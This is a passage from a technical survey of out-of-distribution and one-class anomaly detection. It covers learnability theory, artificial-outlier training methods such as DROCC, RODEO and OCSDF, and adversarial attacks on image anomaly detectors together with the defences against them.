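Even when the user acknowledges having chosen the coordinates, the principle still implies that neither more data nor a better density model can make that choice unnecessary. Fixing the shape of the distribution is not enough either. A normalizing flow maps its data to a standard Gaussian, but in two or more dimensions many different maps do this, and the choice of map affects which points land in the outer region, where anomalies would seem to belong. Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps any two chosen points while leaving the whole distribution unchanged. They first make the distribution uniform and find a disc with the two points at equal distances on opposite sides of its centre. They then rotate the disc by half a turn at that distance, by less further out and not at all at the rim. This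 preserves areas, so the distribution stays uniform, and undoing the first step restores the Gaussian with the two points swapped.

A rule that uses only the distribution and obeys the principle must therefore either accept every point inside the region or flag every one. More rules are possible for points on a line, because a continuous invertible map can only keep or reverse their order. For example, flagging the lowest and highest 2.5% of values obeys the principle on a line, but images have no such order.

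The ratio of two densities also stays the same under a change of coordinates, because the change divides both densities by the same factor. Let g be uniform in x. At x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, the ratio p/g is 0.2 and 1.8. In the coordinate u, p is 1 at both points and g is 5 and 0.56, which gives the same ratios. Le Lan and Dinh prefer ratios because the user has to state the reference distribution g, whereas a user who thresholds the density on pixels relies on a uniform reference without stating it.

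A stored image can take only finitely many values, and relabelling those values does not change any image's probability. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this, but point out that someone still had to choose which inputs to treat as the same value.

### The no-guarantee theorem

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reached a related conclusion without changing coordinates. Any score of a single input is one number, so many different inputs usually share it, even when the score is computed with perfect knowledge of the in-class distribution P. Moving probability between inputs with the same score, while keeping the total for each score fixed, gives a new distribution Q whose scores are distributed exactly like those of P. The detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and AUROC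 is 0.5.

Q can be very different from P, for example when P is a standard Gaussian in the plane. The density of P depends only on the distance from the centre. Moving each draw from P onto the diagonal, at the same distance from the centre, gives one such Q. The point (0.6, 0.8), for instance, moves to about (0.71, 0.71). Every draw from Q lies on a line where draws from P almost never fall, yet neither the density nor the typicality score can distinguish Q from P. A score based on distance from the diagonal would detect this Q but miss some other distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the result to several distributions that a single score cannot distinguish from P or from one another.

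The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible Q, but it does not imply that a detector of threes will miss eights. The proof builds Q from inputs that P itself could produce, so a guarantee may still be possible for OOD inputs outside the support of P.

### Model error and overlapping supports

Zhang and colleagues believe that the house numbers are inputs of this kind. They argue against the typical-set explanation, which Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) also support in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. That explanation implies that house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. If they did, the supports of the two distributions would overlap, and no detector could separate the datasets perfectly.

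Overlap also means that a wrong model can detect outside inputs better than the right one. Zhang and colleagues treated a pretrained Glow flow as the true distribution and briefly trained a second flow on 40,000 of its samples. The second flow fit new samples worse than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but separated them better from celebrity portraits (AUROC 0.98 against 0.96).

They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. Consider strings of 100 digits, each of which is 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise. The all-ones string is the most probable, but it is not typical, because typical strings contain about 75 ones. Replacing one string in the typical set with the all-ones string gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high total probability therefore can't explain why a detector should flag the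 all-ones string.

Zhang and colleagues think it more plausible that the supports do not overlap, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution. The true density of house numbers under that distribution would then be zero, and the models would be wrong. The error could be very small. Suppose P spreads its probability evenly over a million images, and a model moves 1% of it to 10,000 outside images. Each outside image gets a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 left for each in-class image. The average log-likelihood of in-class images, the usual test of a density model, falls only from −13.816 to −13.826.

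In another experiment, they trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST while lowering the likelihood of MNIST images. AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The network can therefore represent a nearly equally good density without giving digits higher likelihood than clothing, although training on both datasets is not one-class training. Ordinary training doesn't reach that solution, perhaps because such models learn local pixel correlations, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for flows.

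The two diagnoses differ on how a perfect model would perform. Zhang and colleagues hold that it would succeed whenever the supports are disjoint. In that case an outside point has zero density, and a change of coordinates can't raise it. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, and answer that even slight Gaussian noise makes any two supports overlap.

That answer is correct but leaves the question mostly unresolved, because the amount of overlap matters more than whether any exists. Two standard Gaussians with centres 20 apart overlap everywhere, yet a threshold halfway between them misclassifies fewer than one draw in 10^23. However, Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether the supports are disjoint. Le Lan and Dinh show that even a perfect density can fail to identify anomalies in some coordinates, but they don't show that it fails in pixel coordinates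 for these datasets. The PixelCNN++ experiment makes model error the better-supported explanation for the failures on images, but it doesn't justify using density as a general definition of an anomaly.

### Conditions for learnability

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked which assumptions would be enough. They consider a collection of possible pairs, each consisting of an in-class distribution and an OOD one. A learner receives n in-class examples and chooses a rule from a fixed set H, such as all the rules that one network can express. With one class, and a share α of OOD inputs in use, the rule's simplest risk is

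risk = (1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × share of OOD inputs accepted

OOD detection is *learnable* if the expected risk of a single learning method approaches the lowest risk in H as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection.

They show that this requires a single rule in H to come close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest share of OOD inputs accepted. Overlap between the class and the OOD inputs prevents this. Suppose the class is uniform between 0 and 1 and the OOD inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting the shared stretch from 0.5 to 1 gives a risk of 0.05 and flagging it gives 0.45. If 90% are OOD, the two figures swap. The learner can't determine α or the position of the OOD inputs from the training data, so it can't choose correctly in both cases. OOD detection is therefore not learnable over all possible pairs,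 unless every rule in H flags the same inputs.

Fang and colleagues prove that even with disjoint supports, OOD detection is not learnable if H has a finite VC dimension, for every point H contains a rule that flags it, and there is no limit to how many points a rule can accept. The *VC dimension* of H is the size of the largest set of points that its rules can split into accepted and flagged in every possible way. Ordinary supervised learning normally works when this dimension is finite.

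They also give conditions that restore learnability, which have concrete meanings for a detector of threes:

- *Finitely many possible inputs and disjoint supports.* With one class, and a rule in H that accepts everything, H must contain every other rule except perhaps the one that flags everything. There are about 10^1888 possible MNIST images, so the condition can hold, but it gives no hope of learning from a few thousand of them.
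- *Finitely many possible in-class distributions.* For each one, a single rule must be nearly the best against all the OOD distributions that could accompany it. The learner then only has to recognise which known distribution it is seeing.
- *Joint coverage of a known region.* An equal mixture of in-class and OOD inputs has a density between fixed positive limits throughout the region. For a one-class network detector, learnability then holds exactly when some rule in H makes no errors, under mild technical conditions. Here a lack of training threes in part of the region is real evidence that inputs there are OOD.
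- *A gap.* If the supports are more than a distance τ apart and the input space is closed and bounded, a nearest-neighbour detector works.

Fang and colleagues also prove that learning is impossible for one-class network detectors if a collection that allows any α contains even one overlapping pair. A mark that one person writes as a 3 and another as an 8 creates such an overlap. They suggest using several labelled classes when overlap is unavoidable, but only conjecture that this can help. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) adapt the theory to common evaluation measures and again find that learning is impossible in some cases.

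### Learning without a sample size fixed in advance

The definition requires one rate for all pairs, which may be too strict. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also allow *non-uniform* learning, in which the learner decides from the data when it has seen enough. This makes several cases learnable:

| Assumption | Learner decides when to stop | Sample size fixed in advance |
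|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | No |
| Gap wider than a known τ | Yes | Only if the class has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and a density of known smoothness for either distribution | Yes | Only if the class has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports and a convex class | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, with an in-class density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

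The first row holds even when H contains every possible rule. A finite sample can't show whether an unseen point belongs to the class or whether an OOD distribution is concentrated at that point, so no method can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α). At α = 0.1 this is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 from accepting everything. The proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, using a set of rules whose VC dimension is 1.

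If a gap of τ separates the class from outside inputs, the learner can safely use the union-of-balls detector of 1980 with a radius of τ. In high dimensions, however, even a learnable problem can require an impossible amount of data.

For a convex class, the natural method accepts the convex hull of the sample, the smallest convex region that contains it. Suppose 99% of the probability is spread along the edge of a disc and 1% lies inside. The hull touches the edge only at training points, so it covers at most 1% of the class's probability, however large the sample. This cannot happen if the class has a probability density, because the edge has no area and would therefore have zero probability.

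### Learning from positive examples, to 2026

Another line of theory assumes that the class is one of a known family of regions. The learner is trained only on examples from inside the true region, but its errors outside that region also count. It can safely accept only the *closure* of its sample, which is the set of points that lie in every region of the family containing the sample. If the regions are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, the closure is the smallest such rectangle around the data, and it approaches the true rectangle as the sample grows.

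Learning from one class fails when each region is one side of a straight line in the plane. If the training points lie on a circle, then for any other point on that circle, one line puts it on the same side as the sample and another separates it from the sample, so the sample doesn't determine which line is right. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, cite the general condition for learning, known since the 1980s, that the family of all finite intersections of the regions must have finite VC dimension. Half-planes fail this condition because they intersect in polygons with any number of sides, whereas rectangles meet it because they intersect only in rectangles.

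Ben-David and colleagues prove that when a learner must output a region from the family itself, learning is possible exactly when the family has finite VC dimension and the learner can always spread its errors so that it rarely accepts any particular outside point. For example, suppose the family contains {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i}. After seeing many 1s and 2s, the learner can't output their closure, {1, 2}, because it is not in the family. It can instead output {1, 2, i}, with i drawn at random from N possibilities, and then it wrongly accepts any particular outside number with a probability of at most 1/N.

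Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, describe a family for which the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether a learner can do without random choices. The result requires an uncountable set of possible inputs, so it doesn't apply to digital images.

Of more practical use is a positive result by Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*. They give the learner unlabelled draws from a reference distribution as well. In the simplest case, no region may have more than 1/σ times as much probability in use as it has under the reference. Every family of finite VC dimension then becomes learnable, and the number of examples grows roughly like

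(VC dimension) / (ε × σ)²

where ε is the error allowed. If the reference is an equal mixture of the inputs met in use and anything else, σ is 1/2. Uniform static is again a poor reference, because it makes σ hopelessly small.

Unlabelled inputs collected during use do not remove the need for assumptions. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that adapt to such inputs. The same unlabelled stream can arise when the class itself has drifted and when OOD inputs have entered. If α is now the permitted false-alarm rate and π the share of OOD inputs, a detector that keeps to α in both cases may retain detection power of no more than

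α / (π + α(1 − π))

With α = 0.05 and π = 0.1, this worst-case ceiling is 0.34.

### Assumptions to state

Someone who builds a detector of threes and wants to claim more than a measured false-alarm rate should therefore state:

- the coordinates or features in which the detector measures density or distance, and why differences there matter, or else an explicit reference distribution;
- the OOD inputs that the claim covers, such as other digits or photographs, and how far from the threes they lie in those coordinates;
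- whether some marks could be either a 3 or something else and, if so, how common OOD inputs are and what each kind of error costs;
- what limits the shape of the class, such as a smooth density or a family of regions that contains the true one;
- whether the training set covers every way of writing a 3 that the detector should accept;
- if the detector adapts during use, what distinguishes a change in handwriting from the arrival of other symbols.

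## Training and attacking detectors with artificial outliers, since 2018

Researchers can train an ordinary classifier to separate the training data from samples of an explicit reference distribution, and an ideal classifier will recover a level set of the density ratio. Finding a reference that works with a realistic number of samples is hard. Since 2018 researchers have tried noise in feature space, generated images, photographs from other datasets, and points found by a search during training. Artificial negatives are also needed to train a detector to resist attacks that disguise outliers as normal inputs, because a training set of threes, for example, contains no eights that an attacker could alter to pass as threes.

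### Why uniform noise leaves a loose boundary

Artificial negatives are much older than deep one-class networks. Forrest and colleagues used them in 1994 to detect computer viruses, and later work imitated how antibodies tell the body's own cells from pathogens. According to *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023), the approach lost popularity because it was less efficient in practice than methods such as the one-class SVM.

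Geometry explains much of the inefficiency. Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023), in *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, give the share of a d-dimensional cube that the largest ball inside it occupies:

share = π^(d/2) / (d × 2^(d−1) × Γ(d/2))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 79% in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten and about one part in 10^889 in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image.

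Suppose the class fills a ball of radius 0.5 centred in a cube with sides of length 1, and the negatives are drawn uniformly from the cube. In two dimensions, many negatives fall just outside the ball, so the classifier can learn where its edge is. In 784 dimensions, about 95% of the negatives lie at a distance between 7.8 and 8.3 from the centre. A classifier could then accept everything within a distance of 1, or even 7, from the centre without making any training errors.

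Uniform draws have the advantage of rarely being mislabelled, because they almost never land inside the class. But any practical number of them covers the space very thinly. Béthune and colleagues point out that different sets of draws therefore produce very different classifiers.

### Noise in feature space

One remedy is to add the noise after a pretrained network has turned the images into features. Oza and Patel (2019), in *One-Class Convolutional Neural Network*, started from AlexNet or VGG16, two networks trained to classify photographs. For each batch of K = 64 in-class images, their method, OC-CNN, draws as many noise vectors gᵢ from a Gaussian centred at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. A small classifier then learns to tell the image features φ(xᵢ) from the noise. With p as its in-class probability, the loss is the usual cross-entropy:

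loss = −(1/(2K)) × Σᵢ [log p(φ(xᵢ)) + log(1 − p(gᵢ))]

Training updates the classifier and the fully connected layers that produce the features, but not the convolutional layers. Because the noise lies close to zero, it serves the same purpose as the origin in a one-class SVM, a comparison Perera and colleagues also make.

Oza and Patel tested OC-CNN on odd-looking objects such as deformed chairs and cars, on the faces of phone users and on Chinese fonts. These are the AUROCs with VGG16:

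| Method | Odd objects | Faces | Fonts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.648 | 0.583 | 0.749 |
| Two-class SVM against the noise | 0.642 | 0.575 | 0.707 |
| SVDD | 0.803 | 0.642 | 0.889 |
| OC-CNN | 0.842 | 0.735 | 0.929 |
| One-class SVM on OC-CNN's features | 0.846 | 0.723 | 0.942 |

The two-class SVM used the same kind of noise with fixed features, and it did slightly worse than the one-class SVM. The noise alone is therefore little use as a second class. The gain came from retraining the features, which improved even the one-class SVM by 0.14 to 0.20.

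However, the loss would be just as low if every photograph, whatever its subject, had features far from zero, so OC-CNN depends on a pretrained network that already separates different subjects. *Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data* (2022) warns against comparing OC-CNN with methods that lack such a network, since the classes of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 overlap.

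### Searching an autoencoder's codes

An autoencoder trained on images of the digit 8 can also copy 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s quite well. Perera, Nallapati and Xiang, in *OCGAN* (2019), attribute this to codes in the bottleneck that training never used. Some of these codes lie between the codes of two different 8s and decode to something like a 1, so the network can use them to copy a real 1 accurately.

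OCGAN tries to make every possible code decode to an 8. It borrows the method of a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. OCGAN has four parts:

- a denoising autoencoder, whose codes a tanh function confines to a cube from −1 to 1 in each dimension;
- a discriminator that compares the codes of real eights with uniform draws from the cube, which pushes the encoder to spread the eights over the whole cube;
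- a discriminator that compares real eights with images decoded from random codes, which pushes the decoder to turn any code into a plausible 8;
- a classifier that learns to tell copies of real eights from images decoded from random codes.

The classifier helps find bad codes that random draws miss. Before each update of the autoencoder, OCGAN takes a batch of random codes and moves each one through five gradient steps towards images that the classifier rejects. It then corrects the decoder by training it to produce convincing eights from these codes too. The autoencoder's total loss is ten times its squared copying error plus the losses from the two discriminators. The anomaly score is still the copying error.

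In the one-vs-rest test on MNIST, the average AUROC rose as Perera, Nallapati and Xiang added each part:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder only | 0.957 |
| With the discriminator for codes | 0.959 |
| With both discriminators | 0.971 |
| With the search for bad codes | 0.975 |

The search added only 0.004, and a variational autoencoder, which needs no discriminators, already reached 0.970. On CIFAR-10, OCGAN averaged 0.657, barely above Deep SVDD's 0.648, and did much worse on cars (0.531 against 0.659) and trucks (0.554 against 0.731). Perera, Nallapati and Xiang note that objects in CIFAR-10 vary in position and background, whereas the digits are centred on plain black. This variation makes it much harder to ensure that every code decodes to a good truck than to a good 8.

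### Borrowing images from another dataset

*Outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, replaces noise with real images from an unrelated dataset. It adds a term for these images to the detector's usual loss. If the detector is a classifier and p(x) is its probability that x comes from outside the class, the loss is

loss = average of −log(1 − p(x)) over the class + λ × average of −log p(x′) over the borrowed images

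The borrowed dataset now serves as the reference distribution in Steinwart and colleagues' argument. The network can reject static just because neighbouring pixels are unrelated, but it can't reject photographs that way, because they have edges, shading and objects.

Liznerski and colleagues found in 2022 that a relatively small number of random photographs could represent everything outside the class well enough to give strong results in one-vs-rest tests on ImageNet classes, and that even one well-chosen image could produce a usable detector. An earlier experiment in COOL with a single image of random pixels was far less successful, so the kind of outlier appears to matter more than the number.

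Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, compared several kinds of outlier while keeping the rest of the training the same. They trained every detector to withstand attacks, but these AUROCs are for unaltered test images:

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.644 | 0.601 | 0.627 | 0.548 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.766 |
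| Images made by RODEO | 0.874 | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.851 |

The tailor-made outliers gave practically no advantage on CIFAR-10, whose images are close in style to ImageNet photographs. They helped most on images that look little like photographs, such as digits and medical scans.

RODEO makes its outliers from the in-class images:

1. Find words close in meaning to the name of the class, such as "nail" for "screw", and add descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw".
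2. Partly cover an in-class image with noise.
3. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, steering the result towards one of the words with CLIP, a network that measures how well a caption fits an image.
4. Discard the result if it still fits the name of the class too well.

The method requires the name of the class and two networks already trained on millions of images of other things. It still trains on only one class of the dataset, but it has much outside information about what the other classes might look like.

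### How near and how varied the outliers should be

A simple model in the RODEO paper shows why distant outliers help less. Suppose the class is a standard Gaussian and the real outliers have the same spread but are centred at 4. A classifier that trains on artificial outliers puts its boundary halfway between their centre and that of the class:

| Centre of the training outliers | Boundary | False-alarm rate | Real outliers missed |
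|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.13% | 16% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.003% | 50% |

In one dimension, the user could fix this by moving the threshold, because all three classifiers rank inputs in the same order and so have the same AUROC. In more dimensions, the direction of the outliers also matters. If the training outliers lie to the right of the class and the real ones lie above it, the score doesn't change as inputs move upward, so no threshold separates the real outliers from the class.

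Using more varied training outliers fixes this. Mirzaei and colleagues consider tight clusters and real outliers that can lie anywhere at a distance α from the centre of the class. If all the training outliers come from one place, the detector misses all real outliers on the opposite side. Spreading them evenly over the sphere of radius α makes the best boundary a sphere of radius α/2, which catches outliers in every direction. Covering a sphere in thousands of dimensions takes too many samples, so in practice methods rely on a guess about which directions are likely.

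Borrowed or generated outliers can also cause a detector to make mistakes. Some may belong to the class, so RODEO discards those that match the class's name. Others may make the detector good at rejecting the training outliers but worse at rejecting anything else.

### DROCC: negatives at a set distance

Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *DROCC*, create negative examples without outside data. They assume that the class lies on a low-dimensional surface, that this surface is nearly flat over short distances, and that the training points cover it well. If so, most points more than a small distance r from a training point lie off the surface, and the network can treat them as outliers.

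With f as the network, θ as its weights and ℓ as the classification loss, DROCC solves

minimise λ‖θ‖² + Σᵢ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), in-class) + μ × max ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), outside)]

The maximum is over points x̃ᵢ whose distance from xᵢ is between r and γr. It selects the point in this shell that the network most confidently misclassifies as a member of the class. Collapse no longer minimises the loss, because a constant network can't give an image and the artificial outlier made from it different labels.

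The algorithm begins with some training on in-class images alone. It then repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Add random Gaussian noise h to each image x.
2. Change h by a small step in the direction that most increases the loss for labelling x + h as outside.
3. Rescale h so that its length is between r and γr.
4. Repeat the last two steps several times.
5. Update the weights, treating x as in-class and x + h as outside.

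For instance, with r = 8 and γ = 2, a change of length 5 grows to 8 and one of length 20 shrinks to 16. For images, Goyal and colleagues set γ to 1, so every negative is exactly r away.

The original formulation keeps each negative at least r away from every training point. Checking all those distances takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm checks only the distance from xᵢ. A negative could therefore land on another real member of the class, but Goyal and colleagues say this did not happen in practice, and they can reduce the weight μ of the negatives as a precaution.

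Averaged over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, their one-vs-rest results were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DROCC | 0.742 |
| DROCC with random negatives at the same distance | 0.693 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.648 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.595 |

Slightly less than half of the improvement over Deep SVDD came from using random negatives at distance r, and the rest came from the search. Searching raised the score for deer from 0.561 to 0.736 but made almost no difference for cats, frogs and ships.

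The radius is the method's weak point. Goyal and colleagues recommend a value around √d/2, which is about 28 for CIFAR-10, but they used 8 for aeroplanes and cars and 40 for birds. Someone with only held-out images of the class can tell when the radius is too small, because the detector will flag many of those images, but can't tell when it is too large without checking whether outliers get through.

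Another reason for caution is that simple nearest-neighbour distance outperformed DROCC in a two-dimensional test. The in-class points lay along a sine wave, and the outliers lay on copies of the wave shifted up or down by 0.2. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 1.000, DROCC 0.968, Deep SVDD 0.659 and the one-class SVM 0.570. When Goyal and colleagues added eight coordinates of noise to a sine wave, DROCC's boundary became inaccurate because the radius had to be large enough for the noise.

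An extension, DROCC-LF, uses some labelled outliers to learn which coordinates matter, and weights its distance measure accordingly. In one test, Goyal and colleagues trained on zeros as the class and ones as the outliers, then added zeros with half their pixels blanked out as harder outliers. When 3% of outliers were allowed through, DROCC-LF accepted 99.4% of real zeros. An ordinary classifier accepted 54%, because it had learned to separate zeros from ones but not to recognise a complete zero.

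### Learning the distance to the support

Béthune and colleagues also search for negatives near the class, but they limit how fast the network's output can change. Their one-class signed distance function (OCSDF) aims to learn the distance from each input to the edge of the support, positive inside and negative outside. If the class fills the interval from 0 to 1, the signed distance is 0.5 at the middle, 0 at either end and −2 at the point 3.

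The network is *1-Lipschitz*, which means that its output never changes by more than the distance the input moves:

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖

To ensure this, every layer uses weights that preserve lengths and an activation function that sorts its inputs in small groups. Neither step can increase the distance between two points, so the whole network can't either.

With y = 1 for in-class examples and y = −1 for negatives, the loss for an example is

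loss = λ × max(0, b − y f(x)) − y f(x)

The first term penalises outputs within a margin b of zero. The second pushes the outputs for the two groups apart. An ordinary network could lower the second term without limit by scaling up its outputs, but here the difference between two outputs can't exceed the distance between their inputs. Béthune and colleagues prove that the best network's output equals the signed distance plus b, both on the class and on the negatives. The proof assumes that the negatives fill all the space at least 2b away from the class.

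To concentrate the negatives near the edge, OCSDF starts from uniform noise and moves each point z towards the place where the current network outputs −b:

z ← z − (η/T) × (f(z) + b) × ∇f(z)/‖∇f(z)‖²

If f(z) = −7, b = 1 and the slope is 1, one full step (η = T = 1) moves the point 6 units, to where the output is −1. In practice, T is a small number of steps and η is a random number between 0 and 1, so some negatives stay further out along the path. Training alternates between moving the negatives and updating the network.

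### A certificate and certified AUROC

The limit on the slope provides a guarantee against deliberate changes. Suppose the detector accepts x if f(x) ≥ t, and an attacker adds a change δ to the image. Then

f(x) − ‖δ‖ ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ‖δ‖

If f(x) = t + m, the altered image scores at least t + m − ‖δ‖, which is above the threshold t whenever ‖δ‖ < m. Likewise, an input flagged with a score of t − m stays below t for any such δ. No attack, whatever its method, can therefore reverse the decision with a change shorter than m.

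On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a margin of 0.3 rules out any change of less than 0.3 to a single pixel. If the attacker changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image equally, the margin rules out changes of less than 0.3/28, or about 0.011, to each pixel.

Conventional networks give much weaker guarantees because their outputs can change sharply with small changes in the input. Béthune and colleagues measured maximum slopes of 27 to 1,421 for these networks on five two-dimensional shapes. At a slope of 1,421, an input whose output is 1 above the threshold may fall below it after moving only 0.0007.

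*Certified AUROC* extends the guarantee to a whole test set. If no change can exceed a length of ε, the attacker can lower an in-class output by at most ε and raise an OOD output by at most ε. A pair surely keeps its correct order if the outputs start more than 2ε apart, so

certified AUROC = probability that f(in-class) − f(OOD) > 2ε

The integral in the paper has the sign of 2ε reversed, but the version here follows from the inequality above. In the small example with in-class anomaly scores of 1, 2, 3 and 7 and OOD scores of 4, 6 and 8, the ordinary AUROC was 10/12. If an attacker can shift each score by 0.6, the certified AUROC is 8/12, or 0.67, because the OOD score exceeds the in-class score by more than 1.2 in only 8 of the 12 pairs.

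Béthune and colleagues report these averages for one-vs-rest tests:

| Length of the change | MNIST, all digits | MNIST, threes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.955 | 0.934 | 0.574 |
| 8/255 (0.031) | 0.932 | 0.900 | 0.531 |
| 16/255 (0.063) | 0.899 | 0.850 | 0.488 |
| 36/255 (0.141) | 0.784 | 0.662 | 0.384 |
| 72/255 (0.282) | 0.575 | 0.269 | 0.225 |

Each length measures the change to the whole image. Even the longest, spread evenly over an MNIST image, changes each pixel by only about 2.6 of 255 brightness levels. The figures are also lower bounds, so a real attack may do less damage.

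OCSDF's score is guaranteed to be stable, but it can still be poor at detecting outliers. Without an attack, OCSDF was slightly better than Deep SVDD on MNIST but much worse on CIFAR-10. After training on cats, it barely exceeded 0.55 when the outliers were dogs. Béthune and colleagues attribute this to measuring distance between raw pixels.

### How far attacks lower AUROC

Deep SVDD's test on altered stop signs used attacks on a classifier, and COOL's fooling test started from meaningless images. More recent tests attack the anomaly score itself. The usual method, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), repeatedly changes every pixel by a small amount α:

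xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ± α × sign(∇s(xₜ))

The attacker uses the plus sign for in-class images, to raise their scores, and the minus sign for OOD images, to lower them. After each step, if a pixel differs from its original value by more than ε, PGD moves it back within that limit. Common values of ε are 2, 4 or 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

Such small changes work because their effects add up. If a score changes by 0.1 per unit of brightness in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moving every value by 8/255 in the worst direction changes the score by 9.6.

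In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025), Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues attacked detectors, including their own method, COBRA, on ten datasets. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 4 levels in small images and 2 in large ones. Transformaly and PatchCore use pretrained features. ZARND, from *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025), measures the distance from an input to the nearest training images, using features from a network already trained to be robust.

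| Detector | Average AUROC, no attack | Average AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.673 | 0.041 |
| PatchCore | 0.759 | 0.031 |
| Transformaly | 0.881 | 0.041 |
| OCSDF | 0.645 | 0.297 |
| ZARND | 0.804 | 0.397 |
| COBRA | 0.841 | 0.658 |

The attack reversed the order of nearly every pair for the three standard detectors. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that changes of at most 2 levels lowered the AUROC of five leading detectors to 0 on photographs of toothbrushes, meaning that every pair was reversed.

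These tests assume a very powerful attacker, who knows the network's gradients and can alter both the in-class and the OOD images. Someone trying to get an OOD image past a detector usually controls only that image. In the small example, lowering the three OOD scores by 4.5 reduces AUROC to 0.33, and also raising the in-class scores by 4.5 reduces it to 0.

### What robust training recovers

*Adversarial training* attacks each training example and then updates the network to classify the altered version correctly:

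minimise the average of max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel of δ larger than ε

If the training set contains only threes, adversarial training can teach the network to recognise altered threes but not altered eights. The choice of artificial outliers therefore matters even more under attack. In the RODEO experiments, the average AUROC of attacked detectors was 0.071 with Gaussian noise as the outliers, 0.365 with ImageNet photographs and 0.656 with RODEO's own images.

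Over a larger set of 11 datasets, RODEO's AUROC averaged 0.837 without an attack and 0.635 with one. Liznerski and colleagues' detector, which uses CLIP, averaged 0.865 and 0.003. RODEO's results under attack varied widely between datasets, from 0.946 on MNIST to only 0.338 on SVHN and 0.149 on the factory defects of MVTec AD. These tests allowed changes of 8 levels in small images, twice as many as the COBRA tests, so the averages for RODEO and COBRA are not directly comparable.

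COBRA makes outliers by applying at least two severe distortions to an in-class image, such as shuffling its parts, cutting and pasting patches or blurring it heavily. It uses no borrowed images or pretrained network. Some distorted images may still look normal, so COBRA fits a mixture of Gaussians to features of the training images and keeps a distorted image only if its likelihood under the mixture is below that of about 95% of the class. Otherwise, it distorts the image again.

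COBRA's training loss builds on *contrastive learning*, which pulls lightly altered copies of the same image together and pushes different images apart. Pushing two in-class images apart is unhelpful because a detector needs the class to be compact. COBRA therefore adds a term that separates each image from its own distorted version. On four datasets, the standard contrastive loss gave an average AUROC of 0.608 under attack. The new loss raised it to 0.677, and adding a classification loss raised it further to 0.710.

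Distorted images resemble factory defects more closely than generated objects do, which may explain COBRA's much better result on MVTec AD. It scored 0.891 without an attack and 0.751 with one. PatchCore scored higher without an attack, at 0.991, but fell to 0.072 under attack.

Adversarial training lowered COBRA's performance on unaltered images. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.907 when they trained it without attacks and 0.841 when they trained it with them. A user who doesn't expect attacks would therefore do better with the version trained without them.

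Some of the AUROC scores reported under attack also look too high. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a successful attack can't raise AUROC. Yet COBRA's score rose from 0.928 to 0.964 on MNIST and from 0.607 to 0.849 on carpets. Either the tables contain errors or the attack failed to find the most damaging changes. COBRA gave similar results under several other attacks, but such tests only show that the attacks tried so far have failed. The certificate for OCSDF covers every change up to a given length, but it is useful only for very small changes and simple images.

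Defences can cost less when the detector starts with strong features. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) examines detectors that compare factory images with a few normal examples, using the features of a large pretrained network. The attack lowered their AUROC from above 0.75 to between about 0.21 and 0.34. With four normal examples, the defended detectors gave these results under attack:

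| Dataset | AUROC, attacked | Loss of AUROC without an attack |
|---|---|---|
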